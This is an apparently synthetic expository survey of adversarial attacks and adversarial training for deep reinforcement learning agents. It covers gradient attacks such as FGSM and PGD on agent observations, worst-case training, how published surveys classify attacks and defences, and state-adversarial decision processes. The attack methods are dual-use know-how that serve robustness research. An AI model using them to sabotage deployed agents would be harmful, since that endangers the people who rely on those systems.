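# Adversarial attacks and adversarial training in reinforcement learning: how the methods are classified and compared, and which combinations lack study

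## Reinforcement learning, adversarial perturbations and worst-case training

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to make a sequence of decisions. The agent acts, its surroundings change, and it receives a numerical reward. Over many attempts, it moves towards the behaviour that collects the most reward. Engineers have trained agents this way to play video games, control robots, drive cars and run power grids.

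An agent that does well in the setting where it learned can do badly in one that differs only slightly. An adversarial attack is a deliberate search for a disturbance, usually a small one, that makes the agent fail. Adversarial training exposes the agent to such disturbances while it learns, so that it fails less. The adversary is whatever picks the disturbance, which may be a short algorithm, a trained network or an opposing player. Some researchers are concerned with sabotage, such as a falsified sensor reading on a power grid. Others train robots in simulators that never quite match the real machine. They reason that an agent able to withstand the worst disturbance within some range will also withstand an accidental mismatch inside that range.

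### The decision process

The usual model of the agent's situation is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. Schott, Delas and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training*, a survey of the field, write it as six parts, $(S, A, T, R, X, O)$. $S$, $A$ and $X$ are the sets of possible states, actions and observations. The other three parts are functions, and they drive each step:

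1. The world is in state $s_t$, and the agent receives an observation $x_t$ with probability $O(x_t \mid s_t)$.
2. The agent takes an action $a_t$.
3. The world moves to a new state $s_{t+1}$ with probability $T(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$. This is the transition function.
4. The agent receives the reward $R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. "Partially observable" means that the agent sees $x_t$ but not the state $s_t$. For example, a walking robot may measure its joint angles but not how slippery the floor is.

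The agent's policy, $\pi(a \mid x)$, is the probability that it takes action $a$ on seeing $x$. Its return is the sum of the rewards over an episode, with later rewards counting for less:

$$G = \sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward 100 steps away counts about 37% as much as an immediate one. The clean return is the return the agent earns when nothing disturbs it.

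Two further quantities measure how good a position or a choice is. The state value $V$ is the return to expect from a state onwards under the policy. The action value $Q$ is the return to expect after taking a particular action first and following the policy from then on:

$$V^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[G \mid s_0 = s], \qquad Q^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[G \mid s_0 = s, a_0 = a]$$

The Bellman equation ties them together. The worth of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted worth of wherever it leads:

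$$Q^\pi(s,a) = \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\,\big(R(s,a,s') + \gamma V^\pi(s')\big)$$

An agent must choose once between two routes. The short route gives a reward of 10 with probability 0.9, but with probability 0.1 the agent falls and gets −20 instead. The safe route always gives 6. The short route's action value is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7, compared with 6 for the safe route, so an agent that maximises its expected return correctly takes the short route.

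Real problems have too many states for a table of values, so deep reinforcement learning stores the policy or the values in a neural network. Three algorithms come up often. DQN (deep Q-network) learns $Q$ for each of a finite list of actions and takes the action with the highest value. To stabilise learning, it replays randomly chosen past experience and computes its training targets with a copy of the network that is updated only at intervals (Behzadan and Munir, 2018, *The Faults in Our π*s*). PPO (proximal policy optimisation) adjusts the policy network directly, making several small updates from each batch of experience. SAC (soft actor-critic) learns a policy and action values together, and rewards the policy for staying random.

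### Adversarial examples and the perturbation limit

Neural networks have a weakness that researchers first found in image recognition. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) made a network misclassify almost any picture with changes a person would hardly notice. They called the altered pictures adversarial examples. Random noise is much less effective. On one small network for reading handwritten digits, adversarial changes averaging 0.058 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, made the network misclassify every image, while random noise of size 0.1 caused no errors.

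Szegedy and colleagues looked for the smallest change that would produce a chosen wrong answer. Much of the later work turns the problem round: it fixes the size of the change and looks for the most harmful one of that size. The fixed size is the perturbation limit, $\varepsilon$, and it means nothing until one says how to measure size. The measure is a norm:

- $L_\infty$, the max norm, is the largest change to any single input.
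- $L_2$ is ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the summed squares.
- $L_1$ is the sum of the absolute changes.
- $L_0$ counts how many inputs changed at all.

Two papers that both report "ε = 0.1" may be describing very different adversaries if they use different norms. A digit image in this data set has 784 pixels. An $L_\infty$ limit of 0.1 lets every pixel change by 0.1, which gives an $L_2$ distance of 2.8. Under an $L_2$ limit of 0.1, one pixel can change by that much only if the other 783 stay the same.

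Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) proposed an explanation in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* for why such small changes have large effects. If a unit computes a weighted sum of $n$ inputs, shifting every input by $\varepsilon$ in the direction that increases the sum raises it by $\varepsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average absolute weight. With 1,000 inputs, $m$ = 0.5 and $\varepsilon$ = 0.01, the sum rises by 5, although each input changes by only 0.01. Random noise lacks this effect because its contributions to the sum mostly cancel.

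### One gradient step, and many

That argument leads straight to an attack. Let $L(\theta, x, y)$ be the loss, a number that measures how badly a network with parameters $\theta$ does on input $x$ when the right answer is $y$. The gradient of the loss with respect to $x$ gives, for each pixel, the direction that makes things worse. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow and colleagues moves every pixel by the full limit in its own bad direction:

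$$x' = x + \varepsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

FGSM takes one backward pass through the network. With $\varepsilon$ = 0.25, it raised one standard network's error rate on the digit images to 89.4%. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) stresses that FGSM is designed for speed rather than for finding the smallest change that works.

A single large step assumes that the loss rises in a straight line, which it does only roughly. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, therefore took many small steps, recomputing the gradient each time and clipping the result back inside the limit. The method now usually goes by the name projected gradient descent (PGD):

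$$x^{k+1} = \Pi_\varepsilon\Big(x^k + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^k, y)\big)\Big)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size and $\Pi_\varepsilon$ is the clipping, which moves any point outside the permitted range to the nearest point within it. In Kurakin and colleagues' tests on photographs, the iterated attack reduced classification accuracy more than the single step did until $\varepsilon$ reached about 48 on the 0–255 pixel scale. By then, the single step was also ruining the images for human viewers.

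In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) examined how close PGD comes to the worst case by restarting it from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The runs ended at very similar losses, and they conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. The experiments were on image classifiers, and they don't rule out rare, much worse points that gradients miss.

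To apply either formula to an agent, the attacker uses the observation as $x$. An agent has no correct label, so the attacker can set $y$ to the action the agent would choose undisturbed and step away from it, or set $y$ to a preferred action and reverse the step to move towards it. Both methods then worsen the agent's current decision without accounting for its later consequences. *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) goes further, measuring robustness with three attacks that must first be trained from experience, separately against each agent.

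### Training for the worst case

An attack that takes little compute can be used during training. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on an equal mixture of clean images and FGSM images, and its error rate on FGSM attacks fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on random noise of the same size left that error rate between 86% and 91%, so the benefit came from the choice of disturbance.

Mądry and colleagues put the idea as two nested problems. An inner search finds the disturbance that raises the loss most, and an outer search finds the parameters that keep that raised loss low. The reinforcement learning version replaces the loss with the return. In the form that Moos, Hansel and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning*, give for uncertain transitions, it reads:

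$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{P \in \mathcal{U}}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi, P}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big]$$

The sum is the return, and the expectation $\mathbb{E}_{\pi,P}$ averages over the randomness that remains once the policy $\pi$ and the transition function $P$ are fixed. The adversary can therefore change the transition probabilities but can't choose individual outcomes. In the minimum, the adversary knows the policy and chooses the $P$ that gives it the lowest expected return. In the maximum, the agent looks for the policy whose worst-case expected return is highest. *Wasserstein Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2019) notes that the same problem is written as a min-max when costs are used instead of rewards.

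The uncertainty set $\mathcal{U}$ contains the disturbed environments in which the agent must do well. It may consist of every floor with friction between two values, or every environment that an adversary can produce by moving each observation by at most $\varepsilon$. Nobody can search such a set completely in a realistic problem. Schott and colleagues describe adversarial training as the practical substitute, in which an attacker supplies disturbances for the situations that the agent reaches. The agent learns to resist the disturbances that the attacker finds, which may not be the worst in $\mathcal{U}$.

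If the adversary in the two-route example raises the probability of a fall from 0.1 to a higher value $p$, the short route is worth $10 - 30p$, while the safe route is still worth 6.

| Highest fall probability in the set | Short route, worst case | Safe route | Max-min choice | Clean return of that choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 7.0 | 6 | short | 7 |
| 0.13 | 6.1 | 6 | short | 7 |
| 0.14 | 5.8 | 6 | safe | 6 |
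| 0.20 | 4.0 | 6 | safe | 6 |

If the adversary can raise $p$ to 0.2, the short route is worth only 4 and the safe route is better. Taking the safe route lowers the return by 1 point in every episode without interference. The agent's choice switches at $p \approx 0.133$, although the routes themselves don't change there, so the choice depends on how large the designer makes the uncertainty set.

An agent prepared for a fall probability of 0.13 takes the short route and has no protection if the real probability is 0.2. The safe route scores 2 points more than the short route when the adversary is present and 1 point less when it is absent, so it is better on average only if the adversary is present more than a third of the time. The max-min objective does not depend on that frequency. Averaging over environments, as domain randomisation does, can lead to the opposite choice. If the designer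 draws the fall probability evenly from 0 to 0.2, its average is 0.1, the short route is again worth 7, and the agent takes it.

A set can also be so large that training against it teaches the agent nothing. If the adversary can make a fall certain on both routes, every policy has a worst case of −20, so the objective can't rank one above another. Schott and colleagues warn more generally that, with an extremely large set, training drifts towards a policy that picks all actions with equal probability. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that any fixed attack strength tends to be too destructive or too weak, because disturbances compound from step to step. Its method adapts the strength during training, and the paper reports agents that withstand a wide range of disturbances while keeping their clean performance.

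### From control theory to attacks on deep agents

Worst-case design is older than deep learning. In the 1980s, control engineers developed H∞ control, which treats errors in a model of a machine as outside forces, or disturbances, and makes the machine as insensitive as possible to the worst of them. The problem is equivalent to a game in which the controller minimises a cost and the disturbance maximises it.

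Morimoto and Doya's *Robust Reinforcement Learning* brought that game into reinforcement learning, first as a conference paper and then in a 2005 journal version. A "disturber" learns to push while an "actor" learns to control. The pushes have no hard limit, but each adds to the reward in proportion to its square, which discourages the disturber from making large ones. The weight on that term controls the size of the pushes, as $\varepsilon$ does elsewhere. After training on a 1 kg pendulum with friction of 0.01, the robust controller could still swing up a 3 kg pendulum with friction of 0.3, while an ordinary controller failed. The ordinary controller needed fewer swings on the original pendulum, so caution again reduced performance under unchanged conditions. A test on one altered pendulum is weak evidence, but it shows the mechanism clearly.

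Also in 2005, two groups published the theory of robust decision processes, which puts the uncertainty set directly on the transition function. By then, the aims of robust control and robust reinforcement learning had diverged somewhat. Traditional robust control aims for stability regardless of reward, as *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems* (2021) points out, whereas robust reinforcement learning aims for a high return under disturbance.

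Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, applied the game to deep networks, training an adversary to push simulated robots at chosen points such as the feet. On four of their five tasks, agents trained this way earned a higher average return than ordinary ones even when the adversary was absent. The loss of average return in the two-route example holds for agents that optimise perfectly, but real training is noisy enough that harder conditions sometimes produce a better policy. Pinto and colleagues also warned that an unreasonably strong adversary can always stop the agent from succeeding. *Taming the Adversary* (2026) reports that the adversary can also learn faster than the agent, which makes its disturbances too aggressive and the training unstable.

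The other line of work came from image recognition and began at almost the same time. Behzadan and Munir date the first reports of attacks on deep reinforcement learning agents to early 2017, when they and, separately, Huang and colleagues used adversarial examples to attack trained policies. These attacks altered only what the agent observed, so they could do harm only by changing its choice of action, whereas pushing a robot's foot changes the state of the world whatever the agent decides.

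## How published surveys classify the methods

A survey of this field needs one scheme that covers altered pixels, physical pushes on robots, corrupted rewards, hostile opponents in games and stolen policies. Published surveys are organised around different questions, so the same attack or defence can fall into different classes.

A criterion for classifying methods should cover every known case and put each method in one class. Readers should be able to apply it using what a paper normally reports. It should also help them choose a defence, so similar countermeasures should work against all attacks in a class. These requirements conflict, because broad classes are easy to apply and cover nearly every method, but they group together attacks that need different defences.

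### Sorting by stage and by component

Behzadan and Munir first divided attacks by whether they occur at training time, while the agent is learning, or at test time, when its policy is fixed. Within each stage, they separated white-box from black-box attacks, which differ in whether the adversary has access to the agent's internal parameters. They then sorted attacks by five possible targets: the environment, the sensors, the reward signal, the actuators and the stored experience that an algorithm such as DQN replays. Their table of published attacks has only three columns, for observations, states and rewards.

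The stage of an attack, training or test, determines when a defender's countermeasure can work. Checks on training data, for example, cannot protect an agent from someone who tampers with its camera a year later. Surveys disagree about how to apply this criterion. Behzadan and Munir list a 2017 attack by Kos and Song on a Pong-playing agent as training-time, whereas Ilahi, Usama and colleagues (2020), in *Challenges and Countermeasures for Adversarial Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning*, list it as test-time. Either label is defensible, because Kos and Song began disturbing the observations only after the agent had reached its best performance. For an agent that keeps learning after deployment, the two stages overlap completely.

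Ilahi and colleagues divided attacks by the part of the learning pipeline that the adversary targets: state, action, reward or model. Corrupted rewards and tampered actions are easy to place in this scheme, but the classes are very uneven in size. Of the 28 papers in their table, 21 fall under "state", which includes altered pixels, spoofed sensors, poisoned training data, obstacles added to a map and a hostile opponent. Because this class is so broad, a defender who knows only that an attack belongs to it knows little about how to stop the attack.

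The scheme also lacks a class for transition probabilities. Ilahi and colleagues start from a decision process with states, actions, rewards and transition probabilities, but their fourth class is "model", meaning the agent's own trained network, which an adversary may modify or copy. Their table lists an attack by Rakhsha and colleagues only under reward, although the attack changes both rewards and transitions.

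Five years later, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used the same four divisions for work published between 2021 and 2025. They present the framework as new and write that, to their knowledge, there was no comprehensive review of attacks and training strategies for deep reinforcement learning agents, although Ilahi and colleagues had already covered both. In their introduction, they list five targets: environment, observations, rewards, actions and policies. Since the framework has only four classes, environment and observations apparently both fall under "state" again.

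### Sorting to match attacks with defences

Demontis, Pintor and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey on Reinforcement Learning Security with Application to Autonomous Driving*, began with a practical complaint: the latest taxonomy before theirs did not let a designer work out which defences would suit a given system. They describe each attack by seven attributes:

- how the agent updates its policy: during interaction or from stored data
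- whether the agent learns a model of its environment
- what the attacker must be able to change or watch, and whether this includes training data
- what the attacker knows
- what the attacker wants
- whether the attack depends on earlier steps
- whether the attacker uses an agent of its own

Policy updates and environment models are properties of the victim. They belong in the list because an attack that works on one kind of learner may not work on another.

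Demontis and colleagues first separate single-agent from multi-agent systems, then group attacks by the damage they do. An integrity attack makes the agent misbehave on particular occasions while the system otherwise works normally. An availability attack stops the system from doing its job, and a privacy attack extracts information, for instance by copying the policy.

The terms "integrity" and "availability" come from computer security, and authors apply them to learning agents differently. If an attacker corrupts the reward so that a delivery robot learns to go to the wrong address, Demontis and colleagues count this as an availability attack, because the robot no longer does the job its owner wanted. Behzadan and Munir define integrity as the ability to learn and carry out policies as the designer intended, so for them the same attack violates integrity.

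The groups also overlap within the survey. Demontis and colleagues discuss the same two-player attack under both integrity and availability. In this attack, a hostile opponent makes the agent lose. They mark it in their table as an attack on training, but also list it in the text among test-time attacks.

### Five criteria for attacks

Schott and colleagues use five criteria:

- The perturbed element is what the adversary changes at a given step: the observation, the action, the current state, the transition or the next state.
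- The altered component is the part of the agent's decision process that changes as a result, either the observation function $O$ or the transition function $T$.
- The objective is to change the agent's immediate decision as much as possible (a divergence objective), or to lower its return or raise a reward of the adversary's own (a return objective).
- The knowledge required is white-box or black-box.
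- The category of computation is direct optimisation, which works out each disturbance afresh, or a learned adversary, which someone has trained in advance.

Their main dividing line is the component that an attack alters, as distinct from the one it perturbs. To perturb is to change a quantity within one step, and to alter is to change a function of the decision process as the agent experiences it. For example, an adversary that adds two degrees to a car's steering perturbs the action. It also alters the transition function $T$, because the same steering command now takes the car somewhere else, even though the simulator's physics are unchanged. Moving the surrounding cars perturbs the state and also alters $T$. Changing the camera image perturbs the observation and alters the observation function $O$.

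All attacks on actions, states and transitions therefore count as dynamics attacks, which, unlike observation attacks, can do harm without changing the agent's decision. This difference is useful to a defender because a policy whose choices barely change when its inputs change slightly is well protected against small observation attacks, but may still lose control of a robot that someone pushes. The finer list of elements matters more to an experimenter, who can change an observation or an action by editing a list of numbers but has to modify the simulator to change a state or a transition.

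The five criteria overlap. The perturbed element determines the altered component. In the summary table of Schott and colleagues, the detailed category of computation also determines the knowledge required. For example, every gradient attack is white-box, and every search without gradients is black-box. The element, the objective and the detailed category are therefore enough to place a method in the table.

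The attacker's knowledge should still be a separate criterion, because an attacker without access to the agent's parameters can still mount a gradient attack by training a copy of the agent and computing gradients on the copy. Schott and colleagues treat this method as a strategy for applying attacks and leave it out of the main table. Behzadan and Munir call it black-box, while Demontis and colleagues call it grey-box, their term for partial knowledge.

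Other cases also show that it can be hard to tell from a paper how much an attacker needs to know. Ilahi and colleagues list an attack that places obstacles in the way of a path-finding agent as white-box, but Schott and colleagues list it as black-box because it only needs repeated trials of the agent. Behzadan and Munir list their own attack on a self-driving agent as black-box in their table but call it white-box in their text. The attack requires access to a trained policy but not necessarily to its parameters, so it would be black-box under a definition based on parameters.

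Schott and colleagues leave out corrupted rewards because, they argue, an agent uses the reward function only during training, so changing it poses no robustness problem during use. This argument holds only if the agent stops learning before deployment, and Schott and colleagues themselves name poisoned reward signals in energy pricing among the threats that motivate the field. They also leave out changes to the sets of possible states, actions and observations, which they regard as a separate problem of unfamiliar inputs.

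The five criteria also do not separate attacks during training from attacks after it. An adversary can alter observations during training to teach the agent a bad policy, or after training to mislead an agent that has learned a good one. Both attacks would fall into the same class, although a defender would have to act at different times. Adding the stage of the attack as a sixth criterion would separate them. Adding the reward function as a third component that an adversary can alter would make room for attacks that corrupt rewards.

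### The same five methods in three schemes

The table classifies five methods under three of the schemes. An asterisk means that the survey does not list the method as an attack, so the entry follows from the survey's definitions.

| Method | Ilahi and colleagues: component | Demontis and colleagues: damage and stage | Schott and colleagues: altered component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient attack on pixels | State | Integrity, test time | Observation function |
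| Learned force on a robot | No clear class; listed as a defence | Integrity, test time* | Transition function |
| Perturbed action | Action | Integrity at test time, or availability if it corrupts training | Transition function |
| Hostile game opponent | State | Both integrity and availability | Transition function |
| Corrupted reward | Reward | Availability, or integrity if only some situations are affected | Left out |

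Ilahi and colleagues group altered pixels with hostile opponents, while Schott and colleagues put them on opposite sides of their main division. An opponent's moves change what happens in the game, whereas altered pixels change only the agent's view of it.

Classifying attacks by the component they alter works better for choosing a defence. Ilahi and colleagues describe a defence that predicts each video frame from earlier frames and actions, and substitutes the prediction when the incoming frame looks suspicious. It detected attacks with 60% to 100% accuracy. Substitution can undo a change to the pixels but not an opponent's move, because the frame that shows the move is accurate.

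The division doesn't fully describe opponents. Ilahi and colleagues describe an opponent that wins by creating natural observations that confuse the agent's network. This opponent acts through the dynamics but does its harm through the agent's perception, so training the agent against random pushes may not help much. Schott and colleagues point to a multi-agent perspective by Standen and colleagues (2025) as particularly relevant to network security, where attackers and defenders are naturally competing agents.

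Demontis and colleagues group attacks by the damage they do. Altered pixels, a push and a test-time change of action fall in one class, since all three lower the return without changing the training data. A separate attribute, what the attacker changes, distinguishes these methods. A designer who uses the scheme therefore needs the full set of attributes, not just the headings.

Learned forces on robots are hard to classify for a different reason. Pinto and colleagues developed them to train better agents, so Ilahi and colleagues discuss the work only as a defence. A disturbance can be used for either attack or defence, so a scheme that puts each paper under one heading misses the other use. Classifying whole papers is also difficult among attacks. One 2017 paper by Behzadan and Munir appears in three cells of their own table because it contains white-box and black-box attacks at test time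 and a black-box attack on training.

### How the surveys sort defences

The lists of defences have even less in common:

| Survey | Main families of defence |
|---|---|
| Behzadan and Munir | Adversarial training, secure exploration, prediction, hierarchical learning, game theory |
| Ilahi and colleagues | Adversarial training, game theory, robust learning, detection, distillation |
| Demontis and colleagues | Reactive: detection, sanitisation. Proactive: adversarial training, game theory, regularisation, distillation |
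| Schott and colleagues | Safe reinforcement learning, general-purpose robustness, methods that use attacks (detection and adversarial training) |
| Wu and colleagues | Adversarial training, competitive training, robust learning, detection, distillation |

Sanitisation removes the effects of an attack from an input or a system. Regularisation penalises a policy during training for being sensitive to changes in its input. In distillation, one network learns to imitate another, which can make the imitating network's decisions less sensitive to such changes. Several of the surveys warn that distillation has failed to defend classifiers against stronger attacks.

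The surveys are least consistent in how they classify training against an adversary. Ilahi and colleagues place Pinto and colleagues' method under game theory because it sets up a contest between agent and adversary. But they place a risk-averse version of it under robust learning, along with a method that alternates between training the agent and training an adversary. All three methods train the agent against an adversary that also learns. Schott and colleagues classify such joint training as adversarial training, and Behzadan and Munir also discuss Pinto and colleagues' method under that heading.

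Robust learning is the least satisfactory of these families because it has become a catch-all for methods that do not fit the others. Ilahi and colleagues define it as a way to withstand training-time attacks, but they include a method that protects against false observations at test time. While the agent is running, this method computes a lower bound on the value of each action and picks the action with the highest bound.

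Demontis and colleagues distinguish more clearly between the two most troublesome labels, adversarial training and game-theoretic defence. They use "adversarial training" for repeatedly retraining the agent on simulated attacks, with no formal guarantee. A game-theoretic defence requires deriving the conditions under which an equilibrium exists and is unique, which readers can check for in a paper. An equilibrium is a pair of strategies that neither side can improve on alone. Game-theoretic defences have stronger theoretical support, but they need more computation and assume that each player knows everything about the other and the game.

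Schott and colleagues' division is also useful because it roughly follows what a designer must know beforehand. Safe reinforcement learning needs experts to define the dangers so that the system can block or penalise unsafe actions. General-purpose methods, such as averaging over several agents or randomising the simulator, don't require the designer to anticipate a particular attack, but they are usually less suited to resisting a specific one. Adversarial training needs an attack to train on, and the agent may remain vulnerable to others.

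Of these surveys, the one by Demontis and colleagues links attacks and defences most closely, because it describes both by most of the same attributes. A designer worried about falsified sensor readings can look for defences tested against altered observations, then check whether the tested agents learned in the same way as their own. The entries still need to be read with care. Demontis and colleagues write that only one defence addresses an attacker's agent inside the environment, yet their table for single-agent systems marks four others as doing so. One of the listed defences, an ensemble of adversarially trained models, was tested only against random disturbances, not against an attacker searching for the worst case.

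## Attacks on what the agent observes

An observation attack falsifies what the agent perceives and leaves the world itself as it was. One step runs as follows:

1. The world is in state $s_t$.
2. The sensors produce an observation $x_t$.
3. The adversary replaces it with a disturbed observation $x'_t$, within whatever limit applies.
4. The agent takes action $a_t$ with probability $\pi(a_t \mid x'_t)$.
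5. The world moves to $s_{t+1}$ with probability $T(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$.

The disturbed observation enters only at step 4, so it affects the rest of the episode only if it changes the agent's decision. For a policy that acts partly at random, a changed decision means changed action probabilities. *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Observations in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes the agent under attack as behaving like an undisturbed agent that follows a different policy.

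The harm from a false observation depends on the agent's situation. If a false GPS reading shifts a car's apparent position by two metres, the car can steer into a wall beside it, but on a wide, empty road it drives straight on as it would have anyway. If the agent has a memory, the error may change a later decision. Memory can also protect the agent. Schott and colleagues report that networks that take in a sequence of observations are less affected by a disturbance to any single one.

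### The first demonstrations

In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017) attacked fully trained agents. They used four Atari games (Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders) and three learning algorithms (DQN, and two that learn a policy directly, TRPO and A3C). Each agent's input was the last four frames, shrunk to 84 × 84 grey pixels with values from 0 to 1. The adversary applied the single-step gradient attack, FGSM, to this input.

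In many cases, perturbations within an $L_\infty$ limit of 0.001 cut the agent's return by half or more. DQN agents were generally the most vulnerable. The limit is about a quarter of one grey level in an 8-bit image (1/255, or about 0.004), so saving the perturbed image in that format would round the changes away. The result therefore applies to an adversary who can edit the network's numerical input. It doesn't show that tampering with a screen or camera would have the same effect.

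Huang and colleagues also tried an $L_1$ limit, which lets the adversary concentrate the same total change on a few pixels. The input has 28,224 values, so a limit equivalent to 0.001 per value allows a total change of about 28, enough to turn 28 values from black to white. In Pong, the most effective attack under this limit drew a fake ball below the real one. For a given ε, the $L_1$ attacks reduced the return most, but a person could see them.

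In *Vulnerability of Deep Reinforcement Learning to Policy Induction Attacks*, Behzadan and Munir (2017) attacked a DQN agent trained on a custom version of Pong. They saved copies of its network during training and attacked each copy on 100 observations from its replay memory, trying to induce a randomly chosen wrong action. An attack that alters only the most influential pixels succeeded every time. FGSM's success rate fell by about one percentage point per 100,000 training observations. More than 70% of the perturbations also worked on a second network trained on the same experience.

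Behzadan and Munir's main experiment disturbed the agent while it was still learning. The adversary first trained a policy to lose at Pong, then altered the frames so that the agent would favour that policy's actions. The agent's reward soon fell below that of an undisturbed learner and stayed there. They present this result as a curve and give no number for the perturbation limit, so it can't be compared with the losses in Huang and colleagues' experiments.

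### The state-adversarial decision process

These experiments showed that agents were vulnerable but did not establish what the best possible defence would be. In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) formally modelled the problem as a state-adversarial Markov decision process. This model adds to an ordinary Markov decision process a set of states $B(s)$ for each state $s$. When the true state is $s$, the adversary may show the agent any state $\tilde{s}$ in $B(s)$ instead.

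In these attacks, an adversary who knows the agent's policy picks the observation that does the most harm. A POMDP doesn't cover this case, although its agent also sees the world imperfectly, because a POMDP fixes the probability of each observation in each state in advance.

Zhang and colleagues assume that the adversary's choice depends only on the current state and follows the same rule throughout. For a fixed policy $\pi$, the value of a state under the worst such adversary satisfies a modified Bellman equation:

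$$V(s) = \min_{\tilde{s} \in B(s)} \sum_a \pi(a \mid \tilde{s}) \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\big(R(s,a,s') + \gamma V(s')\big)$$

The false state $\tilde{s}$ appears only in the policy, while the true state $s$ determines the transition and the reward. If the adversary's rule is known, the equation needs no minimum, and $\tilde{s}$ is whatever that rule shows the agent in state $s$. Otherwise, one can start from any guess at $V$ and apply the right-hand side repeatedly. The values converge to the correct ones because each pass multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma$.

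Finding the worst adversary for a fixed policy is an ordinary decision problem. In the formulation given by *Belief-Enriched Pessimistic Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* (2024), the adversary's action is the state it shows the agent, its reward is the negative of the agent's, and showing $\tilde{s}$ in state $s$ leads to $s'$ with probability $\sum_a \pi(a \mid \tilde{s})\,T(s' \mid s,a)$. With finitely many states and actions, the problem has an optimal deterministic solution. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) also treats finding the adversary as a decision problem, and trains one by reinforcement learning.

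### Why there may be no best policy

The agent's problem is harder. Zhang and colleagues call a policy optimal if it does at least as well as any other policy in every state, with each policy facing its own worst adversary. An ordinary decision process always has an optimal policy, including one that never randomises. Zhang and colleagues proved that neither is guaranteed once an adversary controls the observations.

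An example with two states, A and B, is enough to show an attack on observations. Each episode consists of one decision. Action 1 gives a reward of 1 in state A, action 2 gives a reward of 1 in state B, and the wrong action gives no reward. The agent sees a label, "A" or "B", and the adversary can show either label in either state.

| Policy | Return in A | Return in B |
|---|---|---|
| Trust the label | 0 | 0 |
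| Do the opposite of what the label suggests | 0 | 0 |
| Always take action 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Always take action 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Toss a fair coin | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The first four rows list all the deterministic policies. Each does worse than the coin in at least one state, so randomising can be worthwhile. But the coin isn't optimal either, because a constant action beats it in one state.

No other mixture of actions is best in both states. Suppose a policy takes action 1 with probability $p$ after one label and $q$ after the other, where $p \le q$. In state A, the adversary shows the label that leads to $p$, and the agent earns $p$. In state B, it shows the other label, and the agent earns $1 - q$. The two returns add up to $1 - (q - p)$, which is at most 1, but a policy that was best in both states would have to earn 1 in each.

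The paper's own counterexample has three states and a discount factor of 0.99. The policy that is optimal without an adversary has a value of 100 in every state, but 0 when the adversary interferes. Acting at random has a value of 50 in every state, with or without the adversary. The appendix contains a small mistake in this example, assigning two of the three rewards to moves that the listed transitions make impossible. The two-state example establishes the same two theorems without relying on that list.

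A designer must therefore decide which states matter most. If episodes start in A 70% of the time, always taking action 1 earns 0.7 on average and flipping the coin earns 0.5. Flipping the coin is the right choice if the designer wants the best guarantee whatever the starting state.

Zhang and colleagues suggested that policies with a memory might do better. *Epsilon-Nash Equilibria in History-Dependent SA-MDPs* (Kaplowitz, Bohnet Zurcher and colleagues, 2026) shows that memory can help, but that there may still be no single policy that is best from every starting state. Suppose the world in the example alternates between A and B, and the agent never sees its rewards. An agent that knows it starts in A can count steps, ignore the labels and earn 1 every time. An agent that doesn't know where it starts gains nothing from counting, because the adversary can show it the same sequence of labels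 in both cases.

In the finite games that Kaplowitz and colleagues study, an optimal policy exists once the probabilities of the starting states are given. It forms an equilibrium with the adversary's strategy, so neither side can gain by changing strategy alone. Their algorithm computes approximate equilibria. They have run it on small games and on the Atari game Freeway, looking 12 steps ahead, whereas deep agents usually train and play over thousands of steps.

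### Pixels and feature vectors

The theory allows $B(s)$ to be any set of states, but Zhang and colleagues used an $L_\infty$ limit in their experiments. The meaning of that limit depends on the type of input. Their Atari agents received pixels, while their simulated robots received feature vectors, which are short lists of quantities such as joint angles and speeds, normalised to a common scale. DDPG, in the table, is an algorithm for continuous actions such as motor forces.

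| Task and algorithm | Input | Limit ε | Clean return | Return under the strongest attack reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, DQN | Pixels | 1/255 | 21 | −21 |
| Freeway, DQN | Pixels | 1/255 | 34 | 0 |
| BankHeist, DQN | Pixels | 1/255 | 1,308 | 56 |
| Inverted pendulum, DDPG | Features | 0.3 | 1,000 | 92 |
| Hopper, DDPG | Features | 0.075 | 3,302 | 606 |
| Ant, DDPG | Features | 0.2 | 1,487 | 142 |
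| Reacher, DDPG | Features | 1.5 | −4.4 | −27.9 |

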